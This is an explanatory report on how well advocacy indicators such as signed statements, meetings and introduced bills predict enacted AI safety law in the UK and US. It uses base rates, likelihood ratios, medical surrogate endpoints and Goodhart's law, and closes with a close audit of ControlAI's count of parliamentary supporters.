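# Intermediate indicators of AI safety advocacy progress and how well they predict enacted policy

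## What advocacy groups count, and how a bill becomes law

Groups that campaign for laws on advanced AI usually report their progress in figures that come before any law, such as the number of lawmakers who signed a statement, meetings held, bills introduced, or newspaper articles published. Donors, journalists and often the groups themselves take these figures as signs that a law is getting nearer, but it is less clear how far the figures justify that. On 11 September 2026, for example, more than 70 members of the British Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill that would ban the building of superintelligent AI in the UK. The government had already declined to support the bill, and Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported the same refusal four days after the letter. The campaign gained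 many signatures that week without changing the law.

An *intermediate indicator* is something countable that a campaign reports before any policy takes legal force, and that people take as a sign that enactment is nearer. *Enacted policy* is a statute or binding rule in force. This definition excludes speeches, pledges and voluntary accords. Campaigners reasonably care about these, but an evaluator who accepted them as outcomes would be checking one indicator against another. For example, on 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of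 AI at a summit in November 2027. These are promises, not enacted policy. The previous Labour government, under Keir Starmer, promised comprehensive AI legislation, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that it never came.

Two terms recur in these campaigns. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Superintelligence* means, roughly, AI that would far exceed human ability across most tasks, but the documents that lawmakers sign and introduce define it in quite different ways. An open letter of October 2025, reprinted in part in The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, concerned AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence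 Security Bill*, the term covers any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, two American bills cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

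A specialised hacking system might meet the British definition but fall well short of the one in the open letter. Two lawmakers who both "support a ban on superintelligence" may therefore have backed different laws, so anyone counting them together needs to check what each one signed.

### The indicators in order of distance from a law

The table lists the usual indicators from the furthest from enactment to the nearest. The order roughly follows a bill's path through the US Congress. In the British Parliament, the whole House votes on a bill's principle before a committee works through its text.

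| Indicator | What has happened | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Media mention | A newspaper, broadcaster or online creator covers the campaign or its issue | An editor or creator |
| Meeting | A lawmaker or an aide hears the campaign's case | One lawmaker or aide |
| Signed statement | A lawmaker puts their name to a text that has no legal force | One lawmaker |
| Invitation to testify | A committee asks someone from the campaign, or an ally, to give evidence | The committee or its chair |
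| Bill or amendment introduced | A member formally proposes a new law, or a change to a bill already under way | One member |
| Co-sponsors | Other legislators add their names to the bill | Each of them separately |
| Committee approval | A committee votes to send the bill on | A majority of the committee |
| Floor vote | A whole chamber passes the bill | A majority of the chamber, sometimes more |
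| Signature | A president or governor signs the bill, or the monarch assents to it | The president or governor; in the UK, a formality |

As the right-hand column shows, a campaign needs only willing individuals for the rows down to co-sponsors, and it can succeed there even if everyone else refuses. From committee approval onwards, it needs a majority, and the people who control the agenda must allow a vote. A campaign can therefore reach large numbers in the upper rows with the support of a sympathetic minority, even when there is no prospect of a law.

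Campaigns have their own versions of this ladder. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) describes ControlAI's, which runs from outreach to a briefing, a signature, a public statement, and finally action in Parliament, which can include a debate, an amendment or a bill. A campaign's *ask* is what it requests of a lawmaker at any of these steps. Its *supporter count* is the number of lawmakers who have signed its statement, and its *conversion rate* is the share of briefed lawmakers who go on to agree to the ask.

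Distance in the table is the number of procedural steps left before enactment. It does not measure how much an indicator raises the chance of a law. A newspaper investigation that frightens a government may do more to make a law likely than a bill the government has decided to ignore, even though the bill has fewer steps left.

### Lawmaking in the UK

The British Parliament consists of the elected House of Commons, whose members are MPs, and the unelected House of Lords, whose members are peers. A bill goes through the same stages in each House. First reading is a formal introduction without debate. Second reading is a debate on the bill's principle, with the first real vote. Members then amend the text at committee and report stage, and third reading is the final vote. When both Houses agree on one text, the monarch assents and the bill becomes law.

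A bill's fate depends mostly on who introduced it. Ministers introduce *government bills*, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable and, when it has a majority, most of the votes, since party managers tell its MPs how to vote. A *private member's bill* comes from a member who is not a minister, and it has to pass through the same stages in very little time. The Commons normally sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for such bills, and those whose sponsors came high in a ballot go first. A bill that the House does not reach can advance only if no MP present objects. Ministers who dislike a private member's bill can therefore let its time run out instead of defeating it. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, says these bills rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

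The *Ten Minute Rule* lets a backbencher (an MP without a ministerial or opposition front-bench post) introduce a private member's bill by arguing for it for ten minutes in a full chamber, but it does not entitle the bill to debating time afterwards. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, used it to introduce the superintelligence bill on 8 September 2026, with second reading scheduled for Friday 13 November. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, judged the bill unlikely to become law, but reported that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Members often introduce such bills to raise awareness of an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out. "Bill introduced" is fairly low in the table, close to enactment, but introducing a Ten Minute Rule bill is often closer in substance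 to a media mention.

A bill can succeed in one House and still not become law. Lord Holmes of Richmond's private member's bill to regulate AI reached third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024), but it fell when the general election that summer ended the session. A bill of the same name started again at first reading on 4 March 2025, the only stage listed in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025).

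An *amendment* to a government bill doesn't need its own place in the parliamentary timetable, because the bill already has one. In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It also contained another definition of superintelligence, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests could have been the first in any law. lgonza counts 11 MPs from three parties as co-sponsors. But the government still had a majority, and Mondaq reports that the government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

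Campaigns also report parliamentary events that cannot change the law. An *early day motion* is a motion that MPs sign to show support and that the Commons almost never debates. lgonza describes signing one as a low-commitment act, much like adding a name to a list. Debates commit members to little more. In Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons, a minister gives the final speech and members cannot vote on the topic, as the introduction to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) explains. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) presented the debate that the Welsh MP had secured in the main chamber for 19 November 2026 as the first of its kind. The main chamber has more prestige, but a backbench debate there does not bind the government either. It can oblige a minister to state the government's position on the record, which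 is of some use in judging whether a law is coming.

### Lawmaking in the US

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. It then goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote. Most bills never leave committee. Those that do need a majority in the House of Representatives and, in practice, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, because it usually takes that many to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

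A *co-sponsor* is a legislator who formally adds their name to another legislator's bill. Congress doesn't limit the number of co-sponsors, but the Commons allows at most eleven, so a long list of them is mainly an American indicator.

A single proposal can be counted as several bills introduced. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the US Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced its companion in the House the next day. Each went to a committee, and The Standard reports that neither has become law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, every two years, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce his when the new Congress convenes in January. If Casar does the same, this proposal will have produced four "bills introduced" without a vote on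 any of them.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so they will chair the committees and control the agenda. They are still four votes short of being able to end debate in the Senate on their own, and well short of the 290 House and 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, so a count of friendly legislators leaves out a major obstacle if it ignores the veto.

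Congress enacts much of its legislation by inserting the text of smaller bills into a *vehicle bill*, a larger bill that is likely to pass. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In November 2026 lawmakers were circulating language from four AI chip export bills for possible inclusion in the act, and Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker and the House Democratic leader both favoured adding chip restrictions. The text of a small bill can become law this way while the small bill's own official record still ends at referral to a committee, so an evaluator who checks only bill numbers will record some successes as failures.

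State legislatures follow broadly the same steps, with a governor in the president's place. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. The November elections gave Democrats full control of six more states. State laws count as enacted policy, though Congress can override them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI, raises the question of whether Congress should, and one of its authors was reportedly rewriting it to override only state AI laws that are less stringent.

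### Who publishes the figures, and for whom

ControlAI publishes more of these numbers than most groups. Its *2025 Impact report* claims that in little more than a year the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians and gathered more than 110 British lawmakers as supporters. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, adds a conversion rate of about one in two, two parliamentary debates, 18 media publications, 14 videos with online creators and more than 160,000 messages from constituents to lawmakers in the UK and US. All of these belong to the part of the process that needs only the consent of individuals. The post calls the UK a "proof of concept" for work in other countries, names 2026 as the year to turn UK momentum into policy, and closes by inviting donors to get in touch.

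Donors are the main audience for such reports because a law may take many years and most attempts fail, while a donor has to decide every year whether to fund another year of work. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that has since closed, was set up to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. When it was 30 days from shutting down, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had to ask the public for money. No bill was going to pass in that time, so he had to argue from the group's activities and how well it had carried them out. PauseAI, a protest movement that wants a halt to the most dangerous AI development, Encode, which began as a youth organisation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, face the same timing problem. There are also very few federal AI laws that any group could claim credit for. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative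 Tracker* (2026), a selective list by a law firm, had a single act under "enacted" in February 2026, and that act deals with intimate images published without consent.

Advocates also use the figures in public. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti cites Sobel's bill as evidence of growing political momentum behind an international ban. Miotti heads ControlAI, which wrote the bill, and legislative reporters had given it little chance. Both assessments could be right, since a bill can draw attention and still die for lack of time, but only the reporters were assessing its chance of enactment.

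People outside an organisation can also make its case to donors. lgonza, who assessed ControlAI, belongs to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group allied with it, and discloses the conflict of interest. lgonza compares how quickly ControlAI and eight other British campaigns recruited parliamentarians, and recommends further funding for ControlAI as among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction from AI, but acknowledges that "much remains to be seen about whether this parliamentary support translates into enacted policy".

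## How to test whether an indicator predicts enacted policy

An indicator has *predictive validity* to the extent that knowing it changes the probability of the outcome. If bills with many signatories become law exactly as often as other bills, the number of signatories has no predictive validity, however hard the campaign worked for it. The test has four steps:

1. Fix the outcome: which provision, in which jurisdiction, by what date, and how much dilution still counts.
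2. Find the *base rate*, which is the share of comparable bills or campaigns that end in enactment, before considering anything particular about this one.
3. Find how often the indicator appears among the successes, and how often among the failures.
4. Update the base rate using the ratio of those two frequencies.

The arithmetic is short. Most of the work lies in deciding what counts as a success and in finding the failures.

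### Fixing the outcome

An evaluator should write down which outcome counts before looking at any results, because almost every campaign can report some success afterwards. Zero Hour, a British environmental group, campaigned for years for a Climate and Nature Bill that would have set legally binding targets. Its *Climate and Nature Bill Second Reading briefing* (2025) lists 266 parliamentarians as supporters, including 191 MPs. But the government won a motion to end the debate, according to Tavistock Today's *Climate and nature bill dead in water*, and the bill fell. Zero Hour's *Climate and Nature Bill* still reports several wins, including an annual statement to Parliament, a report from two government departments and a strategy for public participation.

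These concessions may be worth having, but the campaign succeeded only if the outcome is defined as any concession from the government, rather than a statute with binding targets. The supporter count would look like a much better predictor under the looser definition. Goals also change during a campaign. Zero Hour now describes the bill's principles as a guide to its work, and adds that it must respond to "the current political reality".

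AI bills may be weakened before they pass. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before the US Congress in early December, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. Anyone evaluating a licensing campaign needs to decide in advance whether passing FRONTIER would count as success. The campaign may have to settle for even less. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues that winning enough votes to override a presidential veto could mean weakening the rules until they are not especially useful. He sees signs of very large majorities for milder measures such as whistleblower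 protections and mandatory incident reporting.

A usable outcome might therefore read: "By 31 December 2028, a federal statute is in force that lets an agency block the release of an AI model it judges dangerous. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection alone do not count."

An evaluator should record whether the provision became law, not whether the bill with the original number did. An evaluator who tracks bill numbers will miss provisions that pass as part of another bill, and can also record successes that never happened. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) gives the example of a bill on tsunami warnings, about 30 pages long, that became law as the 312-page 21st Century Cures Act. Anyone tracking that bill by number would count the tsunami provisions as enacted, whether or not the final law contained them.

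### An example with 1,000 bills

Suppose a legislature considers 1,000 bills and 30 become law. The indicator is whether at least 50 lawmakers signed a statement backing a bill within six months of its introduction. These figures are invented.

| | Became law | Did not become law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator present | 18 | 194 | 212 |
| Indicator absent | 12 | 776 | 788 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

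The base rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The indicator appears in 18 of the 30 successes (60%) and in 194 of the 970 failures (20%). Dividing 60% by 20% gives a *likelihood ratio* of 3, which means the indicator is three times as common among successes as among failures. A ratio of 1 would mean the indicator carries no information.

The update is easiest in odds. The base rate corresponds to odds of 30 to 970, or about 0.031, and the rule is:

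odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

This gives 0.031 × 3, or about 0.093. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability of 0.093 / 1.093, or about 8.5%. The table gives the same answer, since 18 of the 212 bills with the indicator became law. For a bill without the indicator, the chance falls to 12 in 788, or about 1.5%.

So this indicator does predict enactment, and a bill that has it has nearly triple the chance of becoming law. But more than nine in ten of the bills that had it still failed. A campaign could truthfully report that most laws had this indicator, because 18 of the 30 did, and a reader could easily mistake this to mean that most bills with the indicator became law. A donor reading the report already knows that the indicator is present and wants to know whether a law will follow, so the donor needs the share of bills with the indicator that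 became law.

The base rate often matters more than the indicator. With a base rate of 3%, an indicator would need a likelihood ratio above 32 to make enactment more likely than not. With a base rate of 30%, a ratio of 3 raises the chance to about 56%. Government bills pass far more often than Ten Minute Rule bills, so an evaluator who applies the base rate for all British bills to a Ten Minute Rule bill will greatly overestimate its chance of passing, even with an accurate likelihood ratio.

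Low base rates also make bad forecasts look accurate. About 4% of the bills in Nay's American data became law, so a rule that always predicts failure is right about 96% of the time but misses every law. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (2020) reports results for each outcome separately, which is more informative. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when most predictions of an outcome are correct and most cases of that outcome are predicted. The Kenyan model scored 0.86 on bills that failed and 0.41 on bills that became law.

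Nay's study is a good template for testing an indicator. He trained a statistical model on past Congresses, used it to forecast every bill in the next one, and repeated this for seven Congresses, so the model was always tested on bills that were not in its training data. He forecast each bill twice, first using the information available at its introduction and then using the latest version. When comparing a bill that became law with one that failed, the full model ranked the law higher about 85% of the time at introduction and about 96% of the time with the latest information. Part of that gain probably arose because a revised text showed that a bill was already moving. The text of 87% of bills never changed because they made no further progress.

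A supporter count taken in the last week before a vote may predict the result very well, but a donor who had to decide two years earlier could not have used it. The evaluator should test the indicator using its value from the time when someone would have relied on it.

When a bill is introduced, even a lot of information may improve only modestly on the base rate. Nay also used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. Forecasting every bill at its chamber's historical enactment rate scored 0.035. The full model at introduction, which used the bill's text and thirteen other variables, scored 0.029. A single figure from a campaign's report probably wouldn't do much better.

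### Prediction and causation

An indicator can predict a law without helping to cause it. Suppose ministers privately decide to regulate AI and MPs hear about it. Some sign a campaign's statement because they want to be on the winning side, and a year later the government passes its bill. The number of supporters predicted the law, but the law would have passed even if nobody had signed. A journalist can still use that number to forecast whether a law is coming, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether to pay for more signatures, because extra signatures wouldn't have affected the outcome.

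Raw associations can mislead. In Nay's data, 4.3% of bills that started in the House became law, against 2.5% of those that started in the Senate. But once he took the other variables into account, starting in the House slightly lowered a bill's predicted chance. A campaigner who went by the raw rates might look for a House sponsor when a Senate sponsor would have been at least as good. Nay warns that his adjusted estimates aren't causal either.

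The opposite error is to dismiss an activity because it has no predictive value. If a campaign sends its best people to the bills in most trouble, each meeting might help a little, but the bills with many meetings might still pass no more often than the others because they started out in worse shape. The likelihood ratio would then be 1 or lower, even though every meeting was useful. The same happens if a campaign meets every committee member about every bill, because the bills that fail have then had the same meetings as the bills that pass. This is one reason some evaluators doubt that anyone can measure advocacy at all.

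### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Trials that wait for patients to have heart attacks or die are slow, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes such a substitute as an event in the course of a disease that people believe is a precursor of the outcome they care about. Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful substitute. Lowering it gives a patient no immediate benefit, but earlier trials amply showed that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so trials of a new blood pressure drug only have to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

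The statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to deserve this trust. On his definition, as *Informed decision‐making* presents it, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check this with four criteria:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
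- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome.

Write T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment. Prentice worked with rates of failure over time, but in simple probabilities the last two criteria become:

P(T given S) ≠ P(T)

P(T given S and Z) = P(T given S)

The inequality requires only predictive validity. The equation requires much more, because once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received must give you no further information about the outcome. For a campaign, this would mean that two bills with the same supporter count are equally likely to become law, whether the campaigns obtained the signatures through careful briefings, through many letters from constituents or by asking for less. This is unlikely to be true of any supporter count.

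Prentice's requirement that a surrogate account for the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome is hard to establish in medicine too. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* reports that, in a trial on a cancer of the upper throat, whether patients relapsed or died within two or three years predicted survival at five years. After accounting for this surrogate, the treatment made no statistically significant difference to survival, and the paper concludes that the surrogate met the requirement. However, a small trial can miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the surrogate accounts for the whole effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

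The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors often have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and survivors with more of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the link was plausible because the extra beats can turn into a lethal, chaotic rhythm. Certain drugs suppressed the beats, so they seemed likely to save lives.

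CAST compared these drugs, which *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* names as encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for the first two. The investigators put 755 patients on one of those two drugs and 743 on placebo, and stopped the comparison early, after an average of ten months. Although the extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die from any cause and 3.6 times as likely to die from an irregular heartbeat.

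A campaign could do harm even while its signature count rises, for example by alerting a well-funded opponent or by using up lawmakers' goodwill on a statement too weak to matter. The more common risk is that the count rises but the chance of a law doesn't change.

Two later arguments about CAST also apply to advocacy. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the philosopher Bennett Holman's view that the case was one of massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's financial interests shaped what doctors believed. Campaigns also have an interest in people trusting the figures they publish. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the trial's result to heart conditions it had never covered. Similarly, evidence that co-sponsors predict laws in the US Congress would not show that signatures predict them in the House of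 Lords.

### Missing failures, few laws and long delays

Calculating the likelihood ratio requires both columns of the 1,000-bill table. Someone who studies only famous victories sees only the left-hand column, where the indicator appears in 18 of 30 cases. If the indicator had also appeared in 582 of the 970 failures, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would be useless, but the study of victories would still find it in 18 of 30 cases. This error is called *selection on success*, and it is common because people write histories of the campaigns that won.

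lgonza's post has a related problem, because it compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns that it describes as "well known and relatively successful". One is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which got 412 MPs to sign an early day motion before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The sample also includes Zero Hour, whose bill failed, but it leaves out obscure campaigns that recruited few lawmakers and any that won a law with hardly any public supporters. The comparison can still give some idea of recruitment speed, but it can't be used to estimate a likelihood ratio for supporter counts, because nearly every campaign in it has a high count.

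Indicators for AI policy are also hard to test because almost nothing has passed. The three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe are all still proposals, and SAFE AI is only a discussion draft. Suppose an evaluator finds three comparable AI laws and the indicator was present for two of them. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of enacted laws with the indicator then runs from about 9% to 99%. If the indicator appears in 20% of failures, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5, so three laws are too few to show whether the indicator signals a higher or lower chance of enactment.

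The usual remedy is to add cases from other subjects, such as climate or public health. This enlarges the sample but assumes that AI bills behave like bills on those subjects. It also assumes that the past resembles the present, and Nay notes that relationships in historical data can change without warning. They may be changing now. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November 2026. A likelihood ratio from the 2010s, when few voters thought about AI, may be too low or too high for the new Congress, and nobody will know which until some bills have passed or failed.

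Pending bills create a different problem, because they have neither succeeded nor failed. The American bills to ban superintelligence, for example, were a little over two months old at the start of December 2026. An evaluator who counts them as failures will underrate any indicators they have, and one who drops pending bills may be left with only those that moved quickly. A fixed window avoids both errors. The evaluator can take every bill that is at least, say, four years old and check whether its provisions became law within four years of introduction. This method can't yet use data from the newest campaigns, which donors most want to know about.

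When a long campaign produces several bills, the evaluator also has to decide whether to count bills or campaigns. MPs introduced versions of the Climate and Nature Bill in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024 before the one that reached second reading in January 2025. Counting these as five failures overstates the sample size, because the same group and much the same politics lay behind each bill. If the question is about campaigns, the evaluator should count campaigns throughout.

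### When the indicator becomes a target

Discussing monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The more familiar version of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

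The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in the same decade, now known as *Campbell's law*. It holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. For example, a campaign whose donors reward signatures may brief ten agreeable backbenchers instead of spending a year trying to persuade a hostile committee chair.

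David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Each has a plausible form in advocacy:

- *Regressional*: the measure and the goal don't match perfectly. The campaign with the longest list of supporters will usually owe part of its lead to something other than real support, such as a likeable member of staff.
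- *Extremal*: the relationship changes at extreme values. The first 30 signatories may care a great deal, while the two-hundredth may sign almost anything.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal moved together for some other reason, so pushing up the measure leaves the goal alone. An example is the MPs who sign because they have heard that the government is about to act.
- *Adversarial*: people game the measure. An MP may sign a harmless statement to get rid of a persistent campaigner.

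How much damage this does depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, huge errors are extremely rare, so the effect is weak and a higher measure still tends to mean more of the goal. If huge errors are common enough, and more common than huge values of the goal, then among the highest scores a higher measure goes with less of the goal. For supporter counts, the second case would arise if a few campaigns found wording that nearly everyone will sign. Those campaigns would then have the longest lists, rather than the campaigns with the most committed supporters.

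The simplest way to find such words is to ask for a weaker commitment. In the example of the 1,000 bills, if campaigns replaced "I will vote for this bill" with "this issue deserves attention", far more lawmakers would sign. The number of bills with at least 50 signatories could rise from 18 to 24 among the 30 that become law, and from 194 to 485 among the 970 that don't. The total would rise from 212 to 509, so every campaign could report a better year, even though the number of bills becoming law hadn't changed. But the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.6, and the chance that a bill with the indicator becomes law would fall from 8.5% to 4.7%.

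Real cases are harder to interpret. In a footnote to its 2025 briefing, Zero Hour acknowledges that one of the bill's climate principles had become less ambitious than in an earlier version. The briefing gives a single total of 266 supporters, so outsiders can't tell how many of them would have backed the stronger text, or whether the change attracted any new supporters.

ControlAI moved from a softer ask to a harder one. Its *Campaign Statement* calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and 93 members of the Commons and Lords had signed it by May 2026. Stan reported that the September letter in favour of a ban had more than 70 signatories. A harder ask would be expected to draw fewer signatures, but this comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the campaign had four more months to recruit and the same people may not have signed both.

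## ControlAI's count of UK parliamentarians

ControlAI's supporter count is unusually easy for an outsider to check, because the group publishes the text that lawmakers sign and most of the signatories' names. It began approaching British lawmakers in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. The binding regulation they asked for is still not in force, but that doesn't make the count worthless, since seven months is a short time in which to pass a law. Readers can work out from the published figures what the 125 signatures consist of and how the government responded to the signatories' requests.

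### What the signatories agreed to

The statement on ControlAI's campaign page says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. It praises specialised AI, such as systems for medicine, but asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

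Signatories affirm that eminent people take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, but they don't personally claim that AI could cause it. The statement doesn't call for a ban or name a bill, a regulator or a date. lgonza's summary, "recognising AI extinction risk", is stronger than the text. ControlAI's impact report is closer to the text when it says that its supporters recognise superintelligence as a national security threat.

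The "promise" comes from the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, which pledged binding regulation on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. A Labour MP could therefore sign without contradicting the manifesto they had stood on, and an opposition MP could sign to point out that the government had not kept its promise. lgonza rates the level of commitment as "high", the same as for campaigns that asked MPs to back a particular bill. That rating seems too high, because signing the text does not commit an MP to a vote.

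Signing carried some risk at first because the subject was so unfamiliar, and an MP who signed in early 2025 might have looked eccentric. According to lgonza, when ControlAI started, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. By late 2026 the prime minister was warning a committee of MPs that AI might outrun human control, so a new signature is probably weaker evidence of conviction than an early one.

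### The count over time

The latest figure is from July 2026, when Sobel, the Labour MP behind the superintelligence bill, wrote that he had joined a coalition of "over 125 parliamentarians".

| When | Supporters | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 100 | ControlAI |
| January 2026 | Over 110 | ControlAI |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | lgonza, with data from ControlAI |
| July 2026 | Over 125 | Sobel |

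The first hundred parliamentarians took about a year, or roughly eight a month. The next 25 took about five months, or five a month, and judging by Sobel's figure, the count seems to have grown little after that. But he may have been repeating an old number, and by then ControlAI may have been focusing on the ban instead.

A copy of the public list from 16 May has 120 different names (the Labour MP Kim Johnson appears twice), five fewer than lgonza's total of 125. That total consists of 93 members of the Commons and Lords and 32 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The list has the same 32 devolved members but only 88 from Westminster. The missing five may have signed without agreeing to appear on the website.

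The names show how far the campaign reached in each legislature:

| Legislature | Members | Names on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 650 | 44 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | about 800 | 44 | about 5.5% |
| Scottish Parliament | 129 | 16 | 12.4% |
| Welsh Senedd | 60 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 90 | 7 | 7.8% |

The campaign did best among members of the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, who cannot vote on bills at Westminster. Including them is fair in a measure of awareness, but 93 is a better starting point than 125 for forecasting a British statute. The devolved part of the count also goes out of date. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza's figure, and the Senedd grew from 60 members to 96. A supporter who retires or loses their seat stays in the total until the campaign removes the name.

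lgonza states that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. If 125 people are 8.9% of the total, the total is about 1,404. But the five legislatures together had roughly 1,730 members, which makes the share about 7.2%. The closest match to 1,404 is the membership of the two Westminster Houses alone, at around 1,450, so the calculation probably divided all 125 signatories by a total that left out the devolved members. With the devolved signatories left out as well, the Westminster share is about 6.4%. The error is small, but it falls in the campaign's favour, and lgonza sets the 8.9% beside 6.8% for another campaign's share of local councillors. With the right total, the two are almost level.

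### Meetings and the conversion rate

lgonza writes that the signatories "came from 160+ meetings" and puts the conversion rate at about 48.5%. Those two claims don't fit together as they stand. At 48.5%, 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, and 125 signatures would take about 258 meetings.

The explanation is that lgonza applied the rate only to politicians who did not already support the cause when the meeting began. It excludes those who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the briefing started. So about 47 of the 125, more than a third, seem to have signed without a briefing first changing their minds. This figure is rough because "160+" is a minimum, some politicians may have had more than one meeting, and at least one meeting was with the prime minister's office.

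ControlAI's impact report gives headline figures of over 200 parliamentarians briefed, more than 110 British supporters and a conversion rate of about one in two. The rate may well be correct, but dividing 110 by 200 doesn't confirm it, because the 200 include lawmakers outside the UK. Andrea puts the worldwide total at 279 lawmakers by March 2026, with more than 100 of them in Canada and Germany, and lgonza counts another 18 in the US Congress. That leaves about 160 in the UK, which matches lgonza's figure and the "over 150" on ControlAI's page about its British work.

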